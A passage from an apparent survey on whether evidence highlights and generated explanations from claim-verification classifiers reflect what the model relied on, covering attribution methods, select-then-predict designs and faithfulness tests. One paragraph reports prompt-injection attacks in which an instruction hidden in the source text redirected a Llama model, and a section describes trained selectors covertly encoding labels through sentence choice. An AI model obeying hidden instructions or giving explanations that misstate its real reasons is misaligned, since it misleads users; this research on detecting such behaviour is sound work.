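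Poor retrieval accounts for part of this result. When Usmanova and colleagues gave the models annotated evidence instead of retrieved evidence, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. On SciFact, a set of expert-written biomedical claims, the fine-tuned models given only the claim all scored below 47%, while the best system given evidence scored 70.2%.

Other datasets are also hard to classify from the claim alone. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that fine-tuned RoBERTa and SciBERT models did much worse on its scientific sentence pairs when given only the second sentence. But clues may remain even when language models write the data. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), claim-only classifiers trained on data from one language model did much better on data from other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that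 data from different language models contains similar clues.

### Labels that come from memory

A classifier can also answer without using the source text because it learned the answer in pretraining. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so guessing gives 0.5. Without evidence, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC. A simple classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so the wording of the questions probably doesn't explain the result. The most likely explanation is that the models had already learned the biology.

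Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, looked for the same behaviour in fact-checking. A language model labels a claim and cites the sentences that justify the label. The researchers delete those sentences, run the model again, delete whatever it cites next, and so on. Once the evidence is gone, the label should change to "not enough information". In one FEVER example, a Llama model labelled the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London" as supported. After the researchers deleted the sentence it cited, the model kept the label and cited a different sentence. Across many claims, some "supported" and "refuted" labels stayed the same through every round of deletion.

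In any single case, a label that stays the same after the cited sentence is deleted doesn't prove that the model relied on memory. The model may have cited the wrong sentence at first, or the text may contain other evidence that FEVER's annotators didn't mark. Repeated deletion reduces the second problem but doesn't remove it.

Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to discourage this behaviour, because every training example includes the evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training loss:

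L = −log P(y, E | c, T) − log P(not enough information, no evidence | c, T without E)

E is the set of evidence sentences and y is the correct label. The first term is the ordinary training term, and the second penalises the model for keeping its label when the evidence is removed. On four datasets, models trained this way depended more on the evidence than models with standard fine-tuning.

### Classifiers that match words

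Word overlap is a different kind of shortcut because it uses the source text. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed with their 2019 test set HANS that NLI models rely heavily on word overlap. A classifier that does so might output "supported" for the claim "The visitor thanked the guide" because the source text contains "The guide thanked the visitor". The two sentences consist of the same words, so their word-count cosine is 1.

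If a classifier works much like a similarity score, it can assign a wrong label because of overlap with a sentence that doesn't support that label. The most similar sentence is then probably the one the classifier relied on, since deleting it would remove the overlap and change the label. The explanation would be faithful even though the label is wrong. A high correlation between similarity and reliance could therefore be a bad sign, because it might mean that the classifier works this way.

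Word overlap still helps predict labels in newer tests. *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of deductive reasoning with the labels "true", "false" and "uncertain", reports that a rule based only on word overlap scored 71.8% on its 1,050 test items. A classifier that saw only the statement to judge, without the premises, scored 63.2%. This is partly because the program that generated the items happened to phrase most of the "uncertain" statements more plainly than the others.

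### How ContextCite estimates reliance

The remaining objection is that similarity might track reliance well enough in practice. Testing this requires a measure of reliance to compare it with. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed for generated answers, estimates the effect of every sentence from a limited number of runs:

1. Draw random subsets of the source sentences, so that each sentence has an even chance of being included.
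2. Run the model on each subset and record the probability p of the original answer.
3. Convert each p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The fitted model has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

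where v is 1 if a sentence was present and 0 if it was absent. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, pushes small weights to zero. That works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, for which leave-one-out would need 99. For a classifier, p would be the probability of the label.

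With many runs and no LASSO penalty, each weight would equal the sentence's average effect over all combinations of the other sentences, so duplicate sentences still get credit, as they do with Shapley values. In the earlier example, the two sentences that state the same fact would each get a weight of about 2.2.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with several simpler methods, including the cosine similarity between each source sentence and the generated statement. They used two models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets for question answering and summarisation. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat similarity and the other baselines throughout. Attention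 weights came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

A sentence can also determine the output without being about the subject. In one set of 91 successful attacks on a Llama model, in which an attacker had hidden an instruction to the model in the text, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source 90 times. A selector that looks for text resembling the claim would be unlikely to return such a sentence. This particular attack matters less for a fine-tuned classifier, which isn't trained to follow instructions.

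### Similarity scores in the TokenShapley tests

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two kinds of similarity. Language models summarised 1,000 news articles, and the researchers then removed the sentences each method had identified as the summary's sources. The table gives the average fall in the summary's log-probability. A larger fall means that the method found more influential sentences.

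| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of text embeddings | 0.46 (one figure for both) | |
| Similarity of the model's hidden states | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| ContextCite, 8 runs | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| TokenShapley | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| ContextCite, 64 runs | 1.38 | 1.48 |

If the reported logarithms are natural, removing the sentences chosen by embedding similarity typically made the summary about 1.6 times less likely, while removing those chosen by ContextCite with 64 runs made it about 4 times less likely. Hidden states did better than text embeddings for the Llama model but worse for the Mistral model, so access to the model's internals did not guarantee a better choice.

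The comparison favours ContextCite because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, ContextCite directly optimises this measure. The comparison also has no result for randomly chosen sentences, so it doesn't show how much better than chance 0.46 is.

TokenShapley itself uses similarity. For each token of the answer, it searches the source for places where the preceding text has similar hidden states, and gives credit if the next token there matches the answer token. It then computes Shapley values for this lookup procedure, not for the language model.

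Another of their tests gave the model a list of randomly generated key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. Because the pairs were random, the answer could not have come from pretraining, so a correct answer had to come from one entry in the list. Embedding similarity identified that entry in 57.81% of cases, while ContextCite with 64 runs identified it in every case. But a plain search for an exact match would also have been right every time. When the answer occurs in only one place, matching text can identify exactly what the model used, provided the method matches the right text.

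### Off-topic and same-topic passages

Similarity can look much better than it is if the test is too easy. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions, each with a set of documents. Exactly two documents in each set contained an answer, and the two answers differed. The researchers filled the rest of each set with other documents and measured how well similarity methods and leave-one-out picked out those two. The similarity methods compared each document with the question, much as a selector compares source sentences with a claim. Leave-one-out measured how much less likely the model's answer became when each document was removed.

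When the other documents came from searches on unrelated questions, cosine similarity and BM25 had AUCs close to 1.000 in sets of 24 documents, and leave-one-out scored 0.829. The researchers then replaced the unrelated documents with ones that were on the same topic but didn't contain the answer. In sets of three documents, cosine similarity fell to 0.484 and BM25 to 0.444, about the level of guessing, while leave-one-out scored 0.876. In sets of 24, leave-one-out scored 0.824, close to its 0.829 with unrelated documents.

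These AUCs measure how well a method finds documents that contain an answer, which may not be the documents the model used. If a model answered from memory and ignored both documents, leave-one-out would correctly give them low scores, but its AUC would suffer. The test was also difficult for the similarity method because the same-topic documents were search results for the question, so all of them already resembled it.

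A further test used sets with several interchangeable documents and measured the share of planted answers that appeared in each method's top-ranked documents. Leave-one-out covered 79.2%, which was 14.4 percentage points more than a random ranking. ContextCite covered 10.5 points more than the random ranking and BM25 covered 1.4 points less, though that last difference could be due to chance.

One result was more favourable to similarity. A language model judged which documents supported an answer, and embedding similarity agreed with its 858 judgements about as well as leave-one-out did overall, although leave-one-out was better at identifying the main source. Since the judgements were about support, this fits the view that similarity is closer to a measure of support than of reliance.

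Liu and colleagues also tried both signals in a system that writes several answers in a row and chooses new documents based on which ones it has already used. Leave-one-out raised the share of correct answers found by 1.4 percentage points compared with assuming that the model had used every document. Embedding similarity gave no detectable improvement over that assumption.

### From generated answers to labels

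These measurements come from general language models that wrote answers or summaries, and Liu and colleagues scored whole passages. The four-step argument applies unchanged to a fine-tuned classifier, but the effects may differ in size.

An answer often repeats wording from the sentences it draws on, which helps a selector that compares the source with the answer, as in the ContextCite and TokenShapley tests. A label has no such wording, so the selector can compare the source only with the claim. Repeated wording also affects the log-probability drop, because removing a sentence makes a phrase copied from it less likely even if the same fact appears elsewhere. This effect does not apply to the probability of a label such as "refuted".

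The contrast between off-topic and same-topic passages probably matters more for labels than the exact figures. A single source text is mostly about one subject, so its sentences are closer to the same-topic condition. Most sentences in AmbiFC, for example, came from an article on the right subject but didn't settle the claim.

A developer could measure the correlation for a classifier by removing each source sentence in turn, recording how often the most similar sentence has the largest effect, and comparing that rate with the rate for a randomly chosen sentence. The results should be reported separately for each label, because "not enough information" may behave differently from "supported". If the most similar sentence had the largest effect for 80% of claims, the display would still mislead users for the other 20%, and nothing on the screen would show which claims those were. Checking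 whether the label depends on one displayed sentence takes less computation than estimating the correlation, because it needs only one extra run of the classifier with that sentence removed.

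## When the classifier sees only the selected sentence

A developer can give the displayed sentence a real part in the verdict by running the selector first. The classifier then receives the claim and the selected sentence, and nothing else from the source text. With a selector g and a classifier f, this select-then-predict design computes

s = g(c, T)

y = f(c, s)

where c is the claim, T the source text, s the selected sentence and y the label.

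In the museum example, a classifier that receives only the sentence about free entry in April should label the claim "not enough information", although the full text refutes it. The user would see the evidence the classifier had, but the label would be wrong for the full text.

### What the classifier cannot have read

The design guarantees that the classifier received no text outside the selected sentence. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this property "certification of exclusion" in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. A full-text classifier has no such guarantee, so a developer has to remove the other sentences to test whether they affected the classification.

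The guarantee holds only if the selector passes the classifier text rather than vectors. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that in a model such as BERT, the vector for one word can carry information from every other word in the input. A system that encoded the whole source text and then passed on the vectors for one sentence would let information from the other sentences reach the classifier.

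Other sentences can still affect the label by changing which sentence the selector returns. If someone added "The museum was free to enter in May" to the source text, the selector would return that sentence and the label would probably become "supported".

The classifier may still answer without using the sentence it received, relying instead on the wording of the claim or on what it learned in pretraining. A developer can check for this by also running it on the claim alone.

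Training on selected sentences can make the problem worse. Annotators usually label a claim against the full text, so the training data would pair the April sentence with the label "refuted". With enough examples like this, the classifier would learn to treat a near-copy of the claim as a refutation.

Liu, Niu and colleagues showed how easily a classifier fits text that doesn't justify the label. They trained one on random fragments covering 10% of each beer review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, where guessing gives 50%, so the fragments contained little sentiment. The first classifier did much worse on new reviews, which suggests it had learned accidental features of the training fragments.

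### Fixed similarity selectors and accuracy

Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, compared selected sentences with a full document on a dataset of 15,514 claims containing numbers or dates. Each claim was labelled true, false or conflicting and came with up to 100 retrieved documents. The researchers fine-tuned a separate classifier for each kind of input, which was either the whole top-ranked document or the three sentences closest to the claim, by BM25 or by the cosine similarity of sentence vectors. The scores are macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and averages over the labels.

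| Fine-tuned classifier | Input | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Three sentences, BM25 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa | Three sentences, cosine | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Three sentences, BM25 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Three sentences, cosine | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Full document | 0.88 | 0.42 |

(The paper gives 0.945 for the full document on the validation data, but its scores for the three labels average 0.88.)

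Giving Llama only the selected sentences instead of the full document lowered its score by more than 20 points on the validation data, which came from the same pool as the training data. It did not lower the overall score on the test data, but every classifier did badly there, so the tie is weak evidence that selection is harmless. The effect also varied by label. On "conflicting" claims, Llama scored 0.32 with the full document and 0.11 and 0.15 with selected sentences, as would be expected if the three closest sentences often come from one side of a conflict. On "true" claims, it did better with selected sentences, scoring 0.42 and 0.40 against 0.23 with the full document.

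Poorly selected evidence can make a classifier less accurate than no evidence. On the ClimateCheck data, Usmanova and colleagues found that general language models were less accurate when given the claim with evidence retrieved by BM25 than when given the claim alone.

### Training the selector

A trained selector learns which text to pass on from the labels. Lei and colleagues set the pattern in 2016 by training a selector and a predictor together. Their selector marks each word t of a text x with z_t = 1 to keep it or 0 to drop it, and training minimises

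‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first term is the error of a prediction made from the kept words, where y is the correct output. The second counts the kept words. The third counts switches between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

Besides rating beer reviews, Lei and colleagues used this method to find similar questions on a forum for Ubuntu users. Keeping about 12% of the words gave a ranking score of 54.6, slightly better than the 53.0 for the full question text. The questions' titles alone scored 60.0, so much of the full text was probably noise for this task.

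Keeping or dropping a word is a yes-or-no choice, which ordinary gradient training can't adjust gradually. Lei and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of changes from random samples of selections. Jain and colleagues found that this made the results unstable. With five different random seeds, one version's score on a sentiment task ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. Their alternative, FRESH, separates the training into four steps:

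1. Train a classifier on full texts.
2. Use its attention weights or gradients to score the words of each text.
3. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed share of the text.
4. Train a new classifier on the kept text alone.

The scores in step 2 don't have to be a faithful explanation of the original classifier, because users see only the new classifier's labels. The framework works with any scoring method, so a developer could replace steps 1 and 2 with cosine similarity to the claim and get the fixed design.

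FRESH came close to full-text accuracy on MultiRC, where the model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is true. Its selections were less useful as evidence for people. Given FRESH's continuous passages for 100 MultiRC items, people judged 69% of the answers correctly, compared with 65% for random passages and 87% for passages that humans had marked. With only 100 items, the gap between 69% and 65% could easily be due to chance.

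FRESH selects words or fixed-length passages, while the model in *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) works with whole sentences. It solves the task from each sentence separately and learns to give the highest scores to the sentences that lead to the best predictions. It needs no human-marked sentences, and it performed competitively with an ordinary BERT classifier on three datasets.

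### JEDI and the problem of context

A sentence passed on alone loses its context, such as what "it" refers to in the sentence about the museum's charges. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) introduces JEDI, which keeps the context by encoding the whole source text together with the claim. JEDI first classifies the claim against the full text. If the result is neutral, it stops and returns no passage. Otherwise it extracts short passages that each state one fact and classifies the claim against each. It outputs "contradiction" only if the full-text result is contradiction and at least one passage also contradicts the claim. The same rule applies to entailment, and every other combination gives neutral.

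In one example, the claim is that Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the Ottawa Sun newspaper in the late nineties. JEDI outputs "contradiction" and returns the passage "it was acquired by (then) Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988". The model can identify what "it" refers to because the passage's vector comes from processing the full text.

JEDI isn't a strict select-then-predict system, because text outside the passage can affect the passage's vector and the full-text classification can block the result. Without the full-text check, accuracy on the inference corpus ANLI fell from 65.6% to 59.7%. JEDI ties each "entailment" or "contradiction" label to a passage, but the rest of the text may also have affected the label.

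Training JEDI requires passages marked as decisive, which ANLI doesn't have. Popovič and Färber therefore gave a language model the correct label and had it mark the decisive passages. Its markings had an intersection over union of 69% with manual ones.

### Learning from a teacher's selections

Small models are particularly hard to train with a selector. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, while the predictor needs well-chosen words to become competent. REKD, introduced by Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, adds a larger select-then-predict model as a teacher. The smaller model, the student, minimises

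L = αL_own + (1 − α)L_teacher

L_own measures the student's prediction errors and the length of its selection. L_teacher measures how far the student's selections and label probabilities are from the teacher's, and α sets the balance between the two losses. On film reviews, with about 10% of the words kept, training this way raised the accuracy of a small BERT model from 88.1% to 90.6%.

The table compares the trained methods with full-text models. The scores for FRESH and for Lei and colleagues' method, which Jain and colleagues rebuilt with BERT, are macro-F1 out of 100. The other scores are accuracies.

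| Method | Data | Text kept | With selection | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | MultiRC, answers about a passage | 20% | 64 | 68 |
| FRESH | MultiRC | 20% | 67 | 68 |
| Lei and colleagues | Evidence Inference, clinical trials | 10% | 53 | 73 |
| FRESH | Evidence Inference | 10% | 68 | 73 |
| FRESH | SST, sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 81 | 90 |
| JEDI, short passages | ANLI, inference | Varies | 65.6 | 68.1 |
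| JEDI, whole sentences | ANLI | Varies | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| REKD, BERT Small | IMDB, film reviews | 10% | 90.6 | 88.9 |
| REKD, BERT Mini | IMDB | 10% | 89.2 | 87.7 |

The REKD students beat their own full-text versions, but those versions were trained without a teacher, so the result doesn't show that reading less text improves accuracy. Sentiment is also an easy case for selection, because the verdict usually appears many times in a long review. The sentence-level version of JEDI is more relevant to fact verification, and its performance barely drops.

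Selection may also work on unfamiliar text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained FRESH and another select-then-predict model on reviews from one source and tested them on reviews from others. The two models were about as accurate as full-text models. However, all six datasets concerned sentiment, and selection could work much less well for a claim that depends on one date.

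A classifier can be accurate even when the selector has missed some of the relevant text. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half is enough to predict a positive label, so training puts little pressure on the selector to include the other. For a claim, the missing half might be an exception to a rule.

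### Signalling the label through the selection

A trained selector has access to the whole text, so it can predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of sentence. For example, it might learn to select a present-tense sentence when the claim is false and a past-tense one when the claim is true. For the museum claim, it would select "The museum is open from nine to five." The classifier, having learned the same code, would output "refuted".

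The label is correct. The classifier read only that sentence and relied on it, since a sentence in the past tense would have produced a different label. But the opening hours have nothing to do with whether entry was free.

Training can create such a code even if the data contains no link between tense and truth. Suppose that half of the claims are false and that every source text has sentences in both tenses. The presence of a present-tense sentence then says nothing about the label. Now suppose that the selector, perhaps by accident, passes on a present-tense sentence for 90% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Among claims that arrive with a present-tense sentence, the share that are false is

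0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The classifier can now use tense to predict the label. This rewards the selector for following the code more strictly, which makes tense an even better clue. In an example that Liu, Niu and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, the text selected as the reason for a positive rating of a beer's appearance was a single full stop.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, in jointly trained systems, the optimal selector picks at most one feature if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many input features as labels. One feature is enough because the choice of feature can itself encode the label. With three labels, three distinguishable sentences to choose from would be enough.

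Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for signs of such codes in trained systems. They had a separate classifier predict the system's label from only the positions of the selected words. On IMDB film reviews, it was right 69.1% of the time for the method of Lei and colleagues and 54.2% for FRESH, against 50% for guessing. They note that this doesn't prove the systems used the positions. Reviewers might, for instance, put praise and complaints in different parts of a review. The lower figure for FRESH would fit its separate training, in which the final classifier can't influence the selector.

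As a remedy, Liu, Niu and colleagues train an "attacker" to find selections that push the classifier towards a wrong label. They then train the classifier to give every label equal probability on those selections, so that using them does not help the selector.

### Why a fixed selector is less open to this

A fixed similarity selector can't develop a code, because the labels never change how it ranks sentences.

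It can still reveal something about the label by accident. According to *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), a selector leaks the label if knowing that it made the selection changes the label's probability. For a single sentence, the absence of leakage means that

p(y | c, s, g selected s) = p(y | c, s)

A similarity selector doesn't always meet this condition. If it returns the opening hours for a claim about free entry, then no other sentence in the text is closer to the claim, which makes the label "not enough information" more likely. The classifier could learn to use this clue, which the reader wouldn't find in the selected sentence. But unlike a selector trained jointly with the classifier, a similarity selector can't adapt to strengthen the clue.

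Fine-tuning the similarity encoder on the classifier's labels removes some of this protection. Ranking sentences by an inference model's "contradicts" score raises a similar problem, because that score is already a partial judgment of the claim.

### What readers assume about the selection

Preventing codes doesn't answer Jacovi and Goldberg's wider objection that select-then-predict is "inherently misleading". A reader may take the selected text as a summary, made before the decision and containing what the decision needed, or as evidence chosen to support a decision already made. A trained select-then-predict system doesn't guarantee that either reading is correct.

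Their example is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector treats "Iran" as a sign of a negative review but has learned from human-marked reasons to give the predictor words such as "disappointed". The predictor then outputs "negative". To a reader, this looks like an understandable mistake about one word. But "Iran" drove the result, and the reader can't object to it because the system never shows it. The exclusion guarantee covers only the predictor, since the selector read the whole review.

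Jacovi and Goldberg also object to the loss of accuracy, since people can usually point to their reasons without making worse decisions. On SST, FRESH's error rate rose from about 10% to 19%.

They allow one exception in theory. A selector that truly summarises and has no access to the task could match what readers expect of a summary, though they say no existing model does this. A fixed similarity selector has no access to the task, but it summarises poorly because it keeps the sentence closest to the claim, whether or not that sentence contains what the classifier needs. A caption such as "The classifier read only this sentence" would be accurate, but "The key evidence" would be an overstatement.

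They propose predict-select-verify, in which the classifier labels the claim from the full text, a selector picks a passage, and the classifier runs again on that passage to check that it gives the same label. They also train the classifier on partial texts so that it has seen short inputs before. If the classifier relies on the sentence about the museum's charges, that sentence would pass the check and the April sentence would fail.

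This design keeps full-text accuracy, but it no longer guarantees that the other sentences had no effect on the original label. As with the sufficiency measure, a classifier that uses only the claim would pass with any sentence.

### The same sentence, used in different ways

Even if a classifier read only one sentence, relied on it and gave the right label, the sentence doesn't show how the classifier reached that label. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that with FRESH they know which text the classifier used, but not how it used it.

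*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a BERT classifier that was given the radiology sentence "There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" and predicted no abnormality. (A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air around it.) LIME identified "no" as the word that contributed most to the prediction. "No" would contribute most whether the classifier took into account what the word applies to or merely reacted to its presence.

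Suppose two hypothetical classifiers check the claim "The patient has a pleural effusion" against the selected sentence. The negation classifier identifies which findings are negated in the sentence. The word classifier outputs "refuted" if the sentence contains "no" and "supported" otherwise.

| Source sentence | Negation classifier (correct) | Word classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax." | Refuted | Refuted |
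| "There is a pleural effusion and a pneumothorax." | Supported | Supported |
| "There is a pleural effusion but no pneumothorax." | Supported | Refuted |
| "The pleural space is free of fluid." | Refuted | Supported |
| "There is no rib fracture." | Not enough information | Refuted |

Removing "no" from the original sentence changes both classifiers' labels, so that test doesn't distinguish them. A tester can distinguish them with a sentence that keeps "no" but applies it to something else, or with one that denies the effusion without using the word. A tester can also keep the original sentence and change the claim to "The patient has no pleural effusion." The negation classifier then outputs "supported", while the word classifier still outputs "refuted".

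Select-then-predict makes such tests easier because the tester has only one source sentence to vary. The tester should give each new sentence directly to the classifier, since the selector might otherwise select a different sentence.

Correct answers to all of these inputs would rule out the word classifier but not every shortcut, because an input can rule out only the shortcuts that would misclassify it. For example, a classifier might check whether "no" comes directly before the name of the finding. It would handle "a pleural effusion but no pneumothorax" correctly but fail on "There is no pneumothorax or pleural effusion."

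In Popovič and Färber's results, two models scored almost the same on ordinary test data (ANLI) but very differently on HANS, the word-overlap test. JEDI scored 65.6% on ANLI and 76.9% on HANS. A simpler model, which labels individual words of the source text and learned from the same machine-marked passages, scored 65.8% on ANLI and 33.0% on HANS.

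## Generated explanations and whether they report the model's reasons

A generated explanation can state the step from the evidence to the label, which the reader has to infer when given only a selected sentence. For the museum claim, it might be "The museum started charging visitors in May, so it was not free to enter that month." This justifies the label "refuted", but it reports how the classifier reached the label only if the classifier used that information, and that depends partly on where the explanation came from.

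### Before the label, after it, or from a second model

Let c be the claim, T the source text, y the label and e the explanation. A developer can obtain e in three ways:

- **After the label:** the model outputs y from p(y | c, T), then writes e from p(e | c, T, y).
- **Before the label:** the model writes e from p(e | c, T), usually as step-by-step reasoning (a "chain of thought"), then outputs y from p(y | c, T, e).
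- **From a second model:** the classifier outputs y, and a different model writes e from q(e | c, T, y).

A classifier that outputs only three scores can't write an explanation, so a developer who wants to keep it needs a second model to write one. The second model gets only the label from the classifier, so its input would be the same for all three classifiers that refuted the museum claim for different reasons. It would probably write about the charges each time, which would be a faithful explanation only for the classifier that relied on the sentence about them.

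A model can write a justification for a label it didn't choose. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used model-written explanations of correct answers as examples in prompts. When a model answered a question wrongly, they gave it the correct answer and had it explain that one instead. Such an explanation can't describe how the model reached the correct answer, because the model hadn't reached it.

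A model's written explanation can affect its label only if the model writes it before the label. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Reasoning is causally faithful if the label depends on the written text. An explanation is explanatorily faithful if it describes what drove the decision, whether the model writes it before or after the label.

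An early comparison found no clear advantage in generating the explanation before the label. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tested four set-ups, which differed in whether the explanation was conditioned on a label and whether one model or two produced the label and explanation. No set-up was consistently more faithful than the others.

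### What free text can express

Some labels depend on an inference that no source sentence states. For the claim about *Telos*, a generated explanation can join the two pieces of evidence: "*Telos* is by Forevermore, which formed in Indianapolis, not New York." It can also supply background knowledge, like the remark about race tracks and yards.

Free text is most useful for the label "not enough information", because a model can describe what is missing. In one of Siegel and colleagues' examples, a teacher in the source text warns students about their behaviour in a museum, and the claim is that the teacher wants the class to enjoy the trip. A Qwen model labelled the claim neutral and explained that the warning might only be meant to maintain order. No sentence copied from the source could have made that point. However, a reader has to read the whole source text to verify that evidence is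 missing.

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, conclude that explanations written by large language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. They add that the same model can give different explanations when the prompt changes.

### Fine-tuning a model to write both

A developer can replace the classifier with a model that writes the label and the explanation together, which researchers call self-rationalisation. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on unfamiliar data in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*. They fine-tuned T5-Large and the larger OLMo-7B on claims paired with source texts. The models were trained to write a single string with the label followed by the explanation.

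Because the label comes first, the standard training loss for one example splits into two parts:

L = −log p(y | c, T) − log p(e | c, T, y)

The first part is the ordinary classification loss. The second rewards the model for writing explanations like those in the training data. Neither part compares the explanation with what the model relied on, so a model could learn to recognise contradictions from words such as "nobody" while learning to write explanations about dogs and race tracks.

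The training explanations came from either e-SNLI, where people wrote them, or e-FEVER, a dataset based on FEVER, where GPT-3 wrote them. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 704 models in total, using between 1 and 128 examples per label or a full dataset. They also compared several ways of choosing the examples.

They tested these models on 19 datasets not used for fine-tuning: nine for language inference, six for fact-checking and four for finding errors in machine-written summaries. The fact-checking datasets came with the correct evidence, so the models didn't have to search for it.

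For 13 of the models, crowd workers rated explanations on one dataset of each type. They saw the source text, the claim, the correct label and the explanation, and judged whether the explanation justified the label. "Yes" counted as 1, "weakly yes" as 2/3, "weakly no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. Three people rated each of 1,560 items.

Twelve of the 13 models averaged between 0.59 and 0.68, or roughly "weakly yes". A T5 model trained on only 64 e-SNLI examples per label scored highest, at 0.679, and a T5 model trained on all of e-SNLI scored 0.678. A few hundred explanations may therefore be enough, which would remove much of the cost of collecting them. OLMo trained on all of e-SNLI averaged only 0.41. Yang and colleagues suspect that so much training on one dataset made it forget more general skills.

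To cover all 19 datasets, they used an automatic "acceptability" score from a model trained on human judgements of explanations. Its correlation with the crowd workers' ratings was 0.48, the highest of the four automatic measures they tried. The table gives acceptability and macro-F1 scores, both out of 100, for the two models they selected as best overall. Macro-F1 measures the quality of the labels.

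| Task | OLMo, macro-F1 | T5, macro-F1 | OLMo, acceptability | T5, acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 61.0 | 58.4 | 36.6 | 44.4 |
| Fact-checking | 64.2 | 55.6 | 27.6 | 28.9 |
| Errors in summaries | 66.8 | 52.8 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| All 19 datasets | 63.2 | 56.3 | 30.7 | 34.3 |

The OLMo model learned from 128 e-FEVER examples per label, and the T5 model from all of e-SNLI. Explanations were worst for the summaries, which also have the longest source texts, averaging over 300 words. This is a concern for fact verification, where source texts can be much longer.

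Yang and colleagues also found that models that chose labels more accurately tended to write better explanations. This is partly because the acceptability score measures every explanation against the correct label. A model that chose the wrong label but accurately described its reason would probably get a low score.

The crowd workers rated explanations only for items that the models had labelled correctly. Their ratings therefore measure how well the text justifies a correct label. The ratings can't show how convincing the explanations of wrong labels were, or whether any explanation was faithful.

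### Inserting a word that changes the label

Atanasova and colleagues proposed a test that works in four steps:

1. Record the model's label for a source text and a claim.
2. Insert a word into either text, such as an adjective before a noun, and run the model again.
3. If the label changes, check whether the new explanation mentions the word.
4. If it doesn't, count the explanation as unfaithful.

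In one of their examples, the source text describes a man in a black suit and the claim is "A tall person in a suit." The model labelled this neutral. When they changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the label became contradiction, which is reasonable. But the explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

The models in that 2023 study were versions of T5-base fine-tuned on e-SNLI. The researchers tried up to 16 random insertions per pair of sentences. For 35% to 39% of the pairs, at least one insertion changed the label. In 54% to 60% of these cases, the new explanation left out the inserted word.

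They also tested explanations in the opposite direction, by building a new input from the stated reason. One model labelled a claim neutral and explained that "people are talking" doesn't mean "they are having a chat". When given those two statements as source text and claim, the same model output entailment. They could build such inputs for only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI pairs, and the label changed for roughly a fifth of those.

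The word test can fail an explanation unfairly if the inserted word changed the label only by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text. It can also fail an explanation that paraphrases the word, since studies such as *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) check for the word by string matching, though Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 explanations by hand and found no paraphrases. When the label doesn't change, as Sun points out, the test provides no information about the explanation.

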